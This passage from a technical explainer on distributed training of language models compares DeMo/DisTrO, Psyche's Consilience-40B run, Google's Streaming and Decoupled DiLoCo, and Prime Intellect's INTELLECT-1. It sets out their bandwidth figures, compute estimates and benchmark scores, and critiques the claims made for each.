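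5. It subtracts what it is about to send: m ← m − q. The rest stays in the momentum and can grow until it is strong enough to send.
6. The replicas exchange the positions and strengths of their selected patterns. If several replicas chose the same pattern, they average its strength. The reverse transform then gives the combined update, Q.
7. Every replica applies the same update to its weights: θ ← θ − η·sign(Q), where η is the learning rate.

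All replicas apply the same Q, so their weights stay practically identical and only their momentum differs. DeMo therefore avoids the drift that occurs between replicas in DiLoCo.

Suppose a replica's momentum for a chunk of four weights is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the replica may send only one of the transform's patterns. The strongest is the flat one, which is 0.6 for every weight. The replica sends it and keeps the remainder of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Ordinary sparsification would have sent 0.9 for the first weight and nothing for the others.

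Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* compares this to JPEG, which uses the same transform to compress photographs. Photographs compress well because neighbouring pixels are similar, and Peng and colleagues conjectured that neighbouring entries of the momentum are similar too. Their later experiments give this conjecture little support. The DCT clearly beat sparsification without a transform, but a random set of patterns did about as well as the DCT. The benefit seems to come mostly from spreading each message over many weights.

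### Compression and quality in small models

Peng and colleagues trained models with 300 million and 1.18 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using 64 H100 chips. For comparison, they trained the same models with AdamW and ordinary data parallelism. These are the results for the larger model with 64 × 64 chunks:

| Method | Patterns sent per chunk (k) | Data sent per step | Reduction | Final loss |
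| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | – | 2,417 MB | – | 2.73 |
| DeMo | 32 | 110 MB | 22× | 2.63 |
| DeMo | 8 | 27.6 MB | 88× | 2.64 |
| DeMo | 2 | 6.9 MB | 351× | 2.71 |
| DeMo | 1 | 3.4 MB | 702× | 2.76 |

In the 2024 comparison, DeMo reached a lower loss than AdamW while sending up to 351 times less data, but AdamW ran with default settings. In a later version of the paper, Peng and colleagues tuned AdamW for a 300-million-parameter model, trying eight learning rates, and it then beat DeMo after the same number of updates. Muon did better than both. DeMo therefore loses some quality, which the 2024 comparison didn't show because its baseline was weak.

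The reduction in the table also covers only what each replica sends. In ordinary data parallelism, the machines can add gradients along the way, so each replica receives a single combined gradient. DeMo replicas choose different patterns, so each has to download every other replica's selection. With k = 32, a replica sends 1 number for every 128 in the gradient, but with eight replicas it receives 8 for every 128, which is only a 16-fold reduction. With 128 replicas the reduction would disappear. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which also applies to other methods that send only the largest entries. They recommend DeMo for a small number of data centres, each acting as one big replica.

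In a comparison on eight replicas, DeMo produced a better model than DiLoCo at similar levels of compression. DiLoCo can match a 16-fold reduction in downloads by synchronising every 16 steps, so this comparison doesn't cover the hundreds of local steps for which DiLoCo is best known. DiLoCo's downloads also don't grow with the number of replicas.

DeMo alone would not make home connections practical for training the largest models. At the 88-fold compression setting, each replica of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would upload about 16 GB per step. Each upload would take 35 minutes at 60 Mbps, so uploading alone would take nearly 16 years over 235,000 steps. DiLoCo with 500 local steps would take about 10 years for both uploads and downloads. A later project, Covenant-72B, combined compression with local steps.

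### DisTrO and the Psyche network

Nous Research uses the name DisTrO for a broader set of techniques built on DeMo. Quesnelle, Rolnick and colleagues introduced DisTrO in August 2024 as a family of optimisers that reduce communication by "four to five orders of magnitude", or 10,000 to 100,000 times. In the test described in VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model*, traffic fell by a factor of only 857, from 74.4 GB to 86.8 MB. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* later extended the name to an "optimizer and networking stack" and put the compression at 1,000 to 10,000 times. In the 2024 DeMo experiments, only the smaller model reached compression above 1,000 times, and its loss was then higher than with AdamW.

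Two additions to DeMo make the newer figure more plausible. A replica can send only the sign of each selected pattern, not its strength, which shrinks messages more than threefold, according to Nous Research. Replicas can also start the next step without waiting for the last results to arrive, so each update reaches the weights two steps after the replicas computed it.

Nous Research runs DisTrO on a network called Psyche. A program on the Solana blockchain keeps the list of participants and assigns training text to them at random. The participants exchange their results directly with each other, and they can join or leave between blocks of training steps, for example every 500 steps. In 2024, Nous Research tested the software by training a 15-billion-parameter model on machines from cloud companies such as Oracle and Lambda Labs.

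Psyche's organisers want to open the network to anyone eventually, but they started with whitelisted contributors because they had no practical way to check a stranger's work. The obvious method is to give two contributors the same text and compare their results, but even honest contributors get slightly different numbers on different machines. If the check is too strict, it rejects honest work, and if it is too loose, an attacker can gradually influence the model.

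### Consilience-40B

Consilience was the first big training run on Psyche. Nous Research chose 40 billion parameters partly because a single server with eight data-centre GPUs can train a model of that size, so each contributor could hold a full replica. It planned to train the model on 20 trillion tokens, including about 14 trillion of web text, 4 trillion of multilingual web text and 1 trillion of code. The code portion repeated a smaller collection several times.

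In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested the checkpoint from the first run, which had covered about 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the planned total. They ran the same tests on INTELLECT-1, which also relied on whitelisted contributors, and on models trained in ordinary data centres. The table estimates training compute at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a standard rule of thumb.

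| | Guessing | INTELLECT-1 | LLaMA-2-7B | Consilience | K2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | – | 10 billion | 7 billion | 40 billion | 65 billion |
| Tokens | – | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (10²² FLOP) | – | 6 | 8 | 29 | 55 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 32.7% | 41.7% | 24.2% | 65.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 25% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 31.1% | 53.8% |
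| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 55.8% | 76.0% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25% | 43.8% | 44.2% | 35.2% | 48.0% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 25% | 70.3% | 76.2% | 63.7% | 82.9% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 50% | 63.3% | 69.4% | 57.0% | 76.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 76.1% | 82.5% |

Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and did worse on every test. On MMLU, it scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. It had clearly learned something, since it came close to INTELLECT-1 on a test of everyday physics. Lidin and colleagues were building a competing model and warn that their comparisons are not fully controlled. Still, the scoring is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

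Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the run as a successful test of whether training at this scale was possible over the internet, and says the company is now moving "from provability to performance". The announcement gives no benchmark scores. By November 2025, the non-profit Psyche Foundation's model page listed three trained 40-billion-parameter checkpoints, the last updated on 14 August. All the newer models on the page had 4 billion parameters, and most were tests of different mixtures of training data.

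### Data, recipe or compression

Poor data could explain much of the result. Nous Research chose not to use datasets designed to raise benchmark scores, because it wanted a model that represented human writing in general. About a fifth of the planned text was multilingual, which helps little on tests in English. Compared with INTELLECT-1, Consilience lost the most ground on the two ARC tests of science knowledge, as one would expect from a model trained on too little educational text. Nous Research's next experiments added collections of educational web pages and mathematics, but this is only weak evidence that it blamed the data, since developers routinely test data mixtures before a large run.

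The training recipe may also have hurt the scores. Many developers finish with an annealing stage, in which they lower the learning rate and switch to better data. Nous Research acknowledged that annealing improves benchmark results but left it out at first, planning to release an annealed version later. The tested checkpoint also came from a run that had covered only a small part of its planned text. But the amount of text can't fully explain the scores, because INTELLECT-1 scored higher after training on less text.

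Compression is harder to rule out. The 2024 DeMo experiments went no further than 1.18 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Consilience was 34 times as large and trained on 12 times as much text. Rarely mentioned facts may produce small or infrequent gradients. Sparsification delays these, so it too could hurt a model most on tests of knowledge. The DeMo models with 1.18 billion parameters scored 50 to 55% on ARC-Easy, and Consilience reached only 55.8% with about 400 times as much compute. Even if the two teams scored the test somewhat differently, such a small gain suggests that something went wrong in the larger run, but the runs differed in data and schedule as well as size.

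The best evidence for DisTrO comes from a later model. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes fine-tuning the same 36-billion-parameter model twice, once in the ordinary way with AdamW and once with DisTrO on 24 Psyche nodes. The company reports that the Psyche version did better on a set of tests, and it released both models so that others could check. DisTrO can evidently fine-tune a model of nearly Consilience's size. But the base model had already gained most of its knowledge from ByteDance's training, so the result is only weak evidence that DisTrO can train a model from scratch.

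Separating the explanations would require training Consilience's design on the same text with AdamW and ordinary data parallelism. A run of 100 billion tokens would need about 8% of the original compute and could be compared with Consilience at the same point in training. If the losses matched, compression would be an unlikely cause, at least early in training. Annealing the existing checkpoint on better text would take even less compute, and a sharp rise in its MMLU score would suggest that the data or the recipe was the cause.

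## Google's runs across distant data centres

In April 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model on chips in four regions of the United States. The links between the regions carried only 2 to 5 Gbps, yet training was about as fast as in a single data centre. Google used Decoupled DiLoCo, a version of DiLoCo that also keeps a run going when chips fail and lets different generations of chips work together. Google's most striking figures for the method come from simulations, not from this run.

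### Electricity for a 10-gigawatt run

A company with Google's resources would spread a run over several sites mainly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI cites the head of the utility NextEra, who said some US sites could readily support 1 gigawatt but 5 gigawatts would take some work. Utilities hesitate to build power lines for one huge customer that might go bankrupt. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process.

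Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run that would use spare capacity at existing gas power stations, many of which run only when demand peaks. The Rock Springs plant in Maryland, for example, produces 2% of its potential annual output and has about 800 megawatts to spare. The design puts data centres next to 23 such plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and links them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Together, the data centres would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. That is 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest training run at the time of the study.

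The design uses ordinary data parallelism between the sites. The example model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The required bandwidth follows from these figures:

- Number of updates: 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million.
- Time per update: 100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds.
- Time for the exchange, if it may add at most 5%: about 0.25 seconds.
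- Size of the gradient at 16 bits per number: 72 trillion × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 million gigabits.

A link of 6 million Gbps sends that much in 0.19 seconds, and signal delays bring the total to about 0.22 seconds. Such a link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. But a rich company can buy the bandwidth, since the network costs less than 1% as much as the data centres.

DiLoCo would cut the bandwidth each link needs to about 600 Gbps, a ten-thousandth as much, if the sites sent 4-bit numbers once every 100 steps and spread the traffic evenly. But a run with 23 replicas would probably lose some model quality, and saving 1% of the construction cost doesn't justify that. For a company like Google, low-communication training makes more sense between sites that have no such fibre yet, or as a way to cope with chip failures.

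Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first and to spread runs over distant sites only when they can't get more power in one place. Long links add points of failure, and each site has its own permits and regulators. A single campus can also run any future training method, including one that needs constant communication. The data-centre developer Crusoe says its planned 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. But AI developers now use much of their computing to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Both are easier to spread over several sites than the training that Epoch AI modelled.

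Companies have started with sites fairly close together. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis described four Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska, three of them about 15 miles apart and the fourth about 50 miles away, and forecast that they would form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, splitting the traffic between them into chunks and sending these while the chips were computing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (2026), Google's new Virgo network treats a whole campus as one system, and Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to link clusters in different regions.

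### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic. The link between two sites is idle for hundreds of steps, and then every replica sends its whole pseudo-gradient at once and waits for the average. A company must either pay for a fast link that it rarely uses or let its chips sit idle during each exchange. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes three changes meant to solve this problem.

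First, they divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronised them in turn. Each fragment still trains for H steps between exchanges. With H = 100 and two fragments, the replicas exchange the first fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. The total traffic stays the same, but the peak shrinks to the size of one fragment. A 108-layer model with three layers per fragment sends only a thirty-sixth of its weights at a time.

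Second, the replicas keep training while the data travels. A replica sends its pseudo-gradient for a fragment and takes another τ steps before it needs the result. By then its own weights have changed, so it mixes them with the new shared weights:

θ ← α·θ(local) + (1 − α)·θ(shared)

If a weight has reached 0.78 locally and the shared value is 0.70, an α of 0.5 gives 0.74. With α = 0, the replica would discard the updates it made to that fragment while waiting, and with α = 1 it would discard the other replicas' updates.

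Third, the replicas send only 4 bits per number, one for the sign and three for the exponent. This format can represent only powers of two, so 0.3 might become 0.25 and −0.9 might become −1. The replicas add the received numbers at 32-bit precision, which keeps the rounding errors from growing. Douillard and colleagues found no sign that sending 4-bit numbers reduced quality, even in models with billions of parameters.

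Streaming also saves chip memory. In ordinary DiLoCo, each replica stores the last shared weights and the outer momentum, so it needs two-thirds more memory than it would under data parallelism. A streaming replica needs these on the chip only for the fragment it is synchronising and can keep the rest in the server's ordinary memory. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the extra chip memory falls to about 2%.

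In simulations, Streaming DiLoCo kept chips busy 95% of the time with 1 to 5 Gbps between sites. Data parallelism needed 100 Gbps for a model with 1 billion parameters, 200 for 10 billion and 300 for 100 billion. Streaming DiLoCo's requirement barely grows with model size because larger models take longer to compute each step, which leaves more time to send the data. Doubling the width of a square matrix of weights quadruples the amount of data to send but increases the computation roughly eightfold.

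The simulator modelled only the links between data centres and assumed that everything inside them ran smoothly. Douillard and colleagues also trained real models, with 35 million to 4 billion parameters, using two replicas. Even plain DiLoCo loses almost no quality with two replicas, so these experiments are a mild test.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Every replica in Streaming DiLoCo must still take part in every exchange. If a chip fails, its replica stops, and the others soon have to wait. Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows, because the average time between them is one chip's average time between failures divided by the number of chips. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster with 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds.

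Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed the need to wait. They call each replica a learner. A learner is a large group of chips that can use ordinary data parallelism internally. A separate program, the synchroniser, holds the shared weights and runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. The model has 24 fragments, and one of them is due for synchronisation at each step. Training proceeds as follows:

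1. Each learner trains on its own share of the text without waiting for anyone. After every step, it tells the synchroniser how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum K, have reported. In most of the experiments K was 1.
3. If there is time to spare, the synchroniser waits a little longer for other learners to report. This is the grace window.
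4. The synchroniser fetches the fragment from every learner that has reported and calculates their pseudo-gradients. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text.
5. It combines the pseudo-gradients, applies DiLoCo's outer optimiser and sends the new fragment to all learners.
6. Each learner replaces its own copy of the fragment when the new one arrives, and keeps training in the meantime.

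A learner that has been down briefly continues from its old weights and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a long failure, it first copies the weights and optimiser data from a healthy learner, without stopping any of the other learners.

The grace window uses only time that would otherwise be wasted. The whole exchange has to finish within τ = 2 steps. With 1-second steps, a quorum that takes 0.3 seconds to gather and an exchange that takes 0.7 seconds leave 1 second to spare. The synchroniser can use most of that second to include slower learners without stopping any chip.

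The weight of a learner's update is the number of tokens it has processed, multiplied by its average number of tokens per step. Here are three learners, one of them slow and one with half of its chips out of action:

| Learner | Steps | Tokens per step | Total tokens | Weight | Share of the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 24 | 1 million | 24 million | 24 | 57% |
| Half as fast | 12 | 1 million | 12 million | 12 | 29% |
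| Half of its chips | 24 | 0.5 million | 12 million | 6 | 14% |

The slow learner and the damaged one have processed the same number of tokens, but the damaged one gets half the weight because it used a smaller batch at each step, which made its gradients noisier.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues also changed how the synchroniser averages the learners' updates, or pseudo-gradients. These point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel out when averaged. The average of eight unrelated updates of equal length is only about a third as long as each one (1/√8). Their method averages the lengths and directions separately, so the combined update doesn't shrink as learners are added. With 16 learners and a 2-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 52.7% to 54.5% on text benchmarks and from 28.2% to 33.6% on image benchmarks. They also tried the merging technique behind IsoLoCo,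 but it did worse than plain averaging in their setting. They suggest that such techniques suit models that have trained apart for much longer.

Decoupling makes the result of a run depend on chance, because network delays and failures determine which updates the synchroniser includes. The synchroniser logs these events so that engineers can repeat a run exactly and trace bugs.

### The simulated results

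*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the post that announced the method, compares it with data parallelism. In simulations with eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth and data parallelism needs 198 Gbps. In simulations with frequent hardware failures, chips do useful work 88% of the time with Decoupled DiLoCo and 27% with data parallelism. Google also trained models with both methods, and their average benchmark scores were 64.1% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with data parallelism.

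The bandwidth figures are for a 5-billion-parameter model that takes one second per step and keeps its chips busy 95% of the time. Sending 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones reduces the bandwidth Decoupled DiLoCo needs by a factor of 4, from 3.3 Gbps. Synchronising less often and in the background contributes a further factor of 60. If each step takes five seconds, the requirements fall to 0.17 Gbps for Decoupled DiLoCo and 40 Gbps for data parallelism.

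This simple compression works well down to about four bits per number. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model, exchanging 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the loss by only 0.09%. The loss rose by 32% at 2 bits and by 83% at 1 bit.

The comparison of 88% with 27% exaggerates the advantage over existing practice. The 27% applies to a cluster that can't continue when some of its chips are missing. Google had already described a better approach for Gemini 2.5, called elastic training, which removes the affected group of chips and continues with the rest after a pause. In the simulation, elastic data parallelism does useful work 58% of the time, so eight learners would get about 1.5 times as much done, not more than three times. The table shows the share of useful time for clusters of different sizes:

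| Chips | Data parallelism | Elastic data parallelism | 2 learners | 8 learners | 16 learners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 80% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 54% | 80% | 86% |

As a rule of thumb, a run with M learners wastes about the same share of its time as an elastic run with 1/M as many chips. For example, eight learners sharing 1.2 million chips do useful work 88% of the time, the same as a single elastic run on 150,000 chips.

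The top row is closest to current clusters, which Tom's Hardware says typically have more than 100,000 AI chips. At that size, eight learners raise the useful share from 88% to 98%. This gain is worthwhile in a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but it is much smaller than the chart suggests. The results also depend on the assumed failure rate of once a year per chip, which Douillard, Rush and colleagues chose arbitrarily.

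### The quality of the trained models

A cluster can be busy all the time and still produce a worse model. To test this, Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained real models on thousands of chips and used the simulator to decide when failures occurred. Whenever a simulated chip failed, they reduced the batch by the amount of text that its group of chips would have processed. These are the average scores for 5-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens of text and images:

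| Method | Simulated failures | Text benchmarks | Image benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data parallelism | None | 70.1% | 58.7% |
| Elastic data parallelism | As with 1.2 million chips | 69.7% | 59.4% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | None | 69.8% | 58.8% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | As with 1.2 million chips | 69.8% | 58.6% |

The differences are small enough to be noise, but in shorter training runs Decoupled DiLoCo did slightly worse than data parallelism on images. The team trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters on 26, 72 and 141 billion tokens respectively. Decoupled DiLoCo's average text scores were within a percentage point of data parallelism's at every size, but its image scores were 0.6, 2.1 and 0.9 points lower. At 9 billion parameters, data parallelism scored higher on six of the seven image benchmarks.

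More training seems to remove this gap. The 2-billion-parameter model, when trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, scored 52.1% on images with Decoupled DiLoCo and 50.6% with data parallelism. Commercial models train on far more text than the shorter runs used, so the longer runs are the better guide. But the largest model in these quality comparisons had only 9 billion parameters, and most of the runs used eight learners. With 16 learners, the 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse.

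The team also fine-tuned the 5-billion-parameter models, which bears on the collapse that Acker and colleagues had reported with DiLoCo. All three models went through the same process:

| Benchmark | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo | Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 21.4% | 18.6% | 18.3% |
| GMMLU-lite (knowledge in many languages) | 42.3% | 43.3% | 42.4% |
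| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.8% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 22.0% | 22.6% | 22.0% |

Both Decoupled DiLoCo models scored about 3 points lower on MMLU-Pro but higher in mathematics, with no sign of a collapse. Douillard, Rush and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo has to work as well as data parallelism during the main training, because later stages won't close a gap like the one in Acker and colleagues' model. The Decoupled DiLoCo result shows that damage after fine-tuning isn't inevitable, at least with eight learners that exchange a fragment at every step.

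### The run across four regions

For the 12-billion-parameter run, Douillard, Rush and colleagues placed three learners in the western United States, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. They compared this run with a Decoupled DiLoCo run in a single data centre and a data-parallel run across the same sites. Decoupled DiLoCo was about as fast across the four regions as in one data centre. Douillard reports that it was more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods over the same distance.

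The amount of data explains the difference. At 16 bits per number, the model's gradient is 192 gigabits, which takes 38 to 96 seconds to send at 2 to 5 Gbps. With data parallelism, the chips have to wait for this transfer at every step. An average fragment in Decoupled DiLoCo is 8 gigabits and takes 2 to 4 seconds to send, while the chips keep working. In the actual run, the exchange fitted within a single step.

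The factor of 20 shows how badly data parallelism does over links that were not prepared for it. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the comparison somewhat contrived, because they made no effort to get more than the minimum bandwidth available, while a company planning a large run would reserve more in advance. The comparison with a single data centre is more informative, since it shows that distance added almost no time. The published results for this run cover only speed, so the evidence on model quality comes from the smaller models.

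Douillard describes the method as practical for production-level training, but he presents it as one of several approaches Google is exploring and doesn't say that any Gemini model was trained with it. The run shows that Google can train a model of moderate size over existing connections between its data centres. A model with a trillion parameters would have fragments more than 80 times as large as those in this run. Each step would also take longer to compute, so the required bandwidth need not rise by the same factor, but Google has tested this only in simulation.

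### Mixed chips and spare capacity

Large companies own several generations of chips, and in ordinary data parallelism the fastest have to wait for the slowest. Decoupled learners can run at different speeds, so they can use different generations. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this with eight learners, four on each of two generations of TPUs (Google's own AI chips). The paper's main text gives the generations as v5e and v5p, but the caption to the results gives them as v6e and v5p, as does Douillard.

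The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team artificially varied the speeds by a further 10%. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens in three ways:

| Rule for the synchroniser | Useful time | Text benchmarks | Image benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| Wait for one learner, no grace window | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
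| Wait for one learner, with a grace window | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

Waiting for every learner wasted 16% of the chips' time. Without a grace window, the synchroniser usually had only one learner's update to apply at a time. The chips were always busy, but the model was much worse. The grace window gave the synchroniser time to combine several updates, which restored the model's quality without making any chip wait.

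This experiment is the best evidence that differences in speed need not hurt the model, although the differences were modest. It doesn't cover learners whose speeds differ by a factor of two or more, which a developer might have if it combined chips released several years apart, whether to save money or because of export controls. Each learner also used only one type of chip, so the method doesn't help to mix chips within a learner.

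Google could also use chips that are free only part of the time, for example at night. To test this, Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four permanent learners and added up to 12 more for periods that covered half of the computation. With all 12, training took 0.62 times as long as without them. The ideal is 0.625, because half of the work takes the normal time and the other half takes a quarter as long. Training with data parallelism took 0.80 times as long with the same extra chips as without them.

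With one extra learner, Decoupled DiLoCo finished 10% sooner than with none, while data parallelism took 7% longer. Adding chips to a data-parallel run stops the whole run while the new chips receive a copy of the model, and afterwards every step has to wait for exchanges with distant sites. Model quality was much the same in all these runs. Training on spare capacity is perhaps the most convincing use of Decoupled DiLoCo for a company like Google, because nobody would lay dedicated fibre to chips that are free for only a few hours.

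### Core Automation's longer link

In November 2026, the AI company Core Automation reported a run over a much greater distance. According to the company's own figures, it trained a mixture-of-experts model with roughly 32 billion parameters at two sites about 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometres) apart, connected by a 25 Gbps link.

Google's results make the set-up plausible. A signal takes at least 72 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre, which matters little if the sites exchange data in the background. Bandwidth is a tighter limit, since sending an update for all 32 billion parameters takes about 20 seconds at 16 bits per number, or 5 seconds at 4 bits. That would slow ordinary data parallelism badly, but a method that synchronises every few dozen steps would have ample time to send it. The model is nearly three times as large as the one Google trained across four regions, but the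 link is at least five times as fast. With only two sites, the run would also avoid most of the quality loss that comes with many replicas. Measuring any remaining loss would require a second run with the same model and text at a single site.

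## INTELLECT-1 and its successors

Volunteers trained models together over the internet before DiLoCo existed. From 2018, people around the world ran Leela Chess Zero, a program that played chess against itself on their computers and sent the games to a central server, which trained the model. In 2021 Michael Diskin and colleagues trained a small Bengali language model with 40 volunteers. They used Hivemind, software that needs no central machine. The computers find each other through a shared directory, and the run continues if some drop out. But the computers still had to exchange gradients for every update, which is practical only for a small model.

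The start-up Prime Intellect combined Hivemind with DiLoCo in July 2024. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) first repeated Google's main experiment with a 150-million-parameter model. Eight DiLoCo replicas reached a perplexity of 13.73, against 13.68 for data parallelism with the same computation. DiLoCo had reached the lower perplexity in Google's experiment, but Google's replicas started from a partly trained model. Starting from scratch, DiLoCo learned more slowly and caught up only at the end of the run.

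The team then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on four servers in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, over links of 127 to 935 Mbps. The servers synchronised after every 500 local steps. Those steps took 67.5 minutes and synchronising took 5, so communication took only 6.9% of the time. In a separate comparison at the same model size, perplexity was 6% higher than with data parallelism when using 500 local steps, but only 2% higher when using 125. With 125 steps, the servers would have computed for just 17 minutes between exchanges, and communication would have taken about 23% of the time.

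### How INTELLECT-1 worked

Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on 1 trillion tokens between 10 October and 22 November 2024. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), 30 companies and individuals contributed computing power. The run started with 4 servers and grew to as many as 14, spread over North America, Europe and Asia. Each server had eight H100s, so the run used up to 112 chips. The servers were data-centre machines with connections of 0.5 to 4 Gbps.

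Each server held a full copy of the model and trained it for 100 steps between exchanges, a deliberately cautious choice. The servers sent their pseudo-gradients at 8 bits per number instead of 32. Together, these cut communication by a factor of 400 (100 × 4). Jaghouar and colleagues also mention a factor of 2,000, but that would have required 500 steps between exchanges.

The servers exchanged data in a ring, each passing pieces of the update to its neighbour. The slowest link limits the speed of the whole ring, so the order of the servers affects the speed. Suppose four servers, A to D, are connected by 2 Gbps links, except for a 0.5 Gbps link between A and C. The ring A–B–C–D avoids the slow link and runs at 2 Gbps, while A–C–B–D runs at 0.5 Gbps. Connections sometimes slowed down for no apparent reason, so the software kept measuring them and looking for the fastest order.

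Every server sent a signal every two seconds, and the others dropped any that stayed silent for six seconds. A new server first had to copy the current model from another one, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The team tried letting the other servers continue training during the copying, but the newcomers' loss rose briefly when they started training. The team chose to pause the whole run instead, since new servers joined only every few days. The system coped well with single departures, but when 4 of 12 servers disappeared at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

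### Compute and utilisation

Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP (6 × 10 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens). DeepSeek-V3, which appeared a month later, took about 55 times as much.

The 100 local steps took about 38 minutes wherever the servers were. The time for an exchange depended on distance:

| Location of the servers | Median time for an exchange | Compute utilisation | Share of the chips' maximum speed |
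| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No exchange | – | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

In the global run, computing took 2,280 seconds out of 2,749, a utilisation of 83%. Jaghouar and colleagues give the length of a global exchange as 7 minutes in one passage and 10 minutes in another. The published utilisation matches the median of 469 seconds, or 7.8 minutes. The average may well have been higher, because some exchanges took up to twice as long as the median.

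The last column shows the arithmetic the chips did as a percentage of their theoretical maximum. Meta reached 38 to 43% when it trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, according to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralised training. INTELLECT-1's chips were almost as productive, although a model that fits on one server is much easier to train efficiently than the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters.

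These figures leave out interruptions. The final phase of training began at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through, which implies some 93,000 steps in total. At 38 minutes per 100 steps, the computing would take nearly 25 days, and exchanges at the global speed would add about 5. The run lasted 42 days, so by this estimate it spent about 60% of its time computing and roughly 12 days doing neither. Pauses for new servers and restarts after failures probably explain part of those 12 days.

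### How good the model was

Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with models that companies had trained in ordinary data centres. The table adds an estimate of each model's training compute. The scores differ from those in Lidin and colleagues' comparison with Consilience, probably because the two teams ran the tests differently.

| Model | Compute (10²² FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
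| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 4.2 | 35.1% | 50.4% | 78.2% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6.0 | 37.5% | 52.1% | 72.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 6.3 | 26.2% | 47.6% | 78.2% |
| LLaMA-13B | 7.8 | 46.9% | 56.1% | 81.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 8.4 | 45.3% | 54.1% | 78.6% |

INTELLECT-1 did better than Falcon-7B, the model closest to it in compute, on the two knowledge tests but worse on HellaSwag. LLaMA-13B used only 1.3 times as much compute and clearly beat INTELLECT-1 on all three tests.

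The other models all date from 2023, so this is a lenient comparison. More than half of INTELLECT-1's training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a newer collection of educational web pages that should help on tests like MMLU. Better data should let a model beat older ones that used the same compute, but INTELLECT-1 was roughly average for its compute by 2023 standards.

DiLoCo may be partly responsible. Experiments by Charles and colleagues suggest that a run with up to 14 replicas would have a loss perhaps 1 or 2% higher than with data parallelism. By their scaling law, that is roughly equivalent to losing 20 to 35% of the compute. But differences in training text can easily have a larger effect, and Prime Intellect did not train a second model on the same text in a single data centre for comparison.

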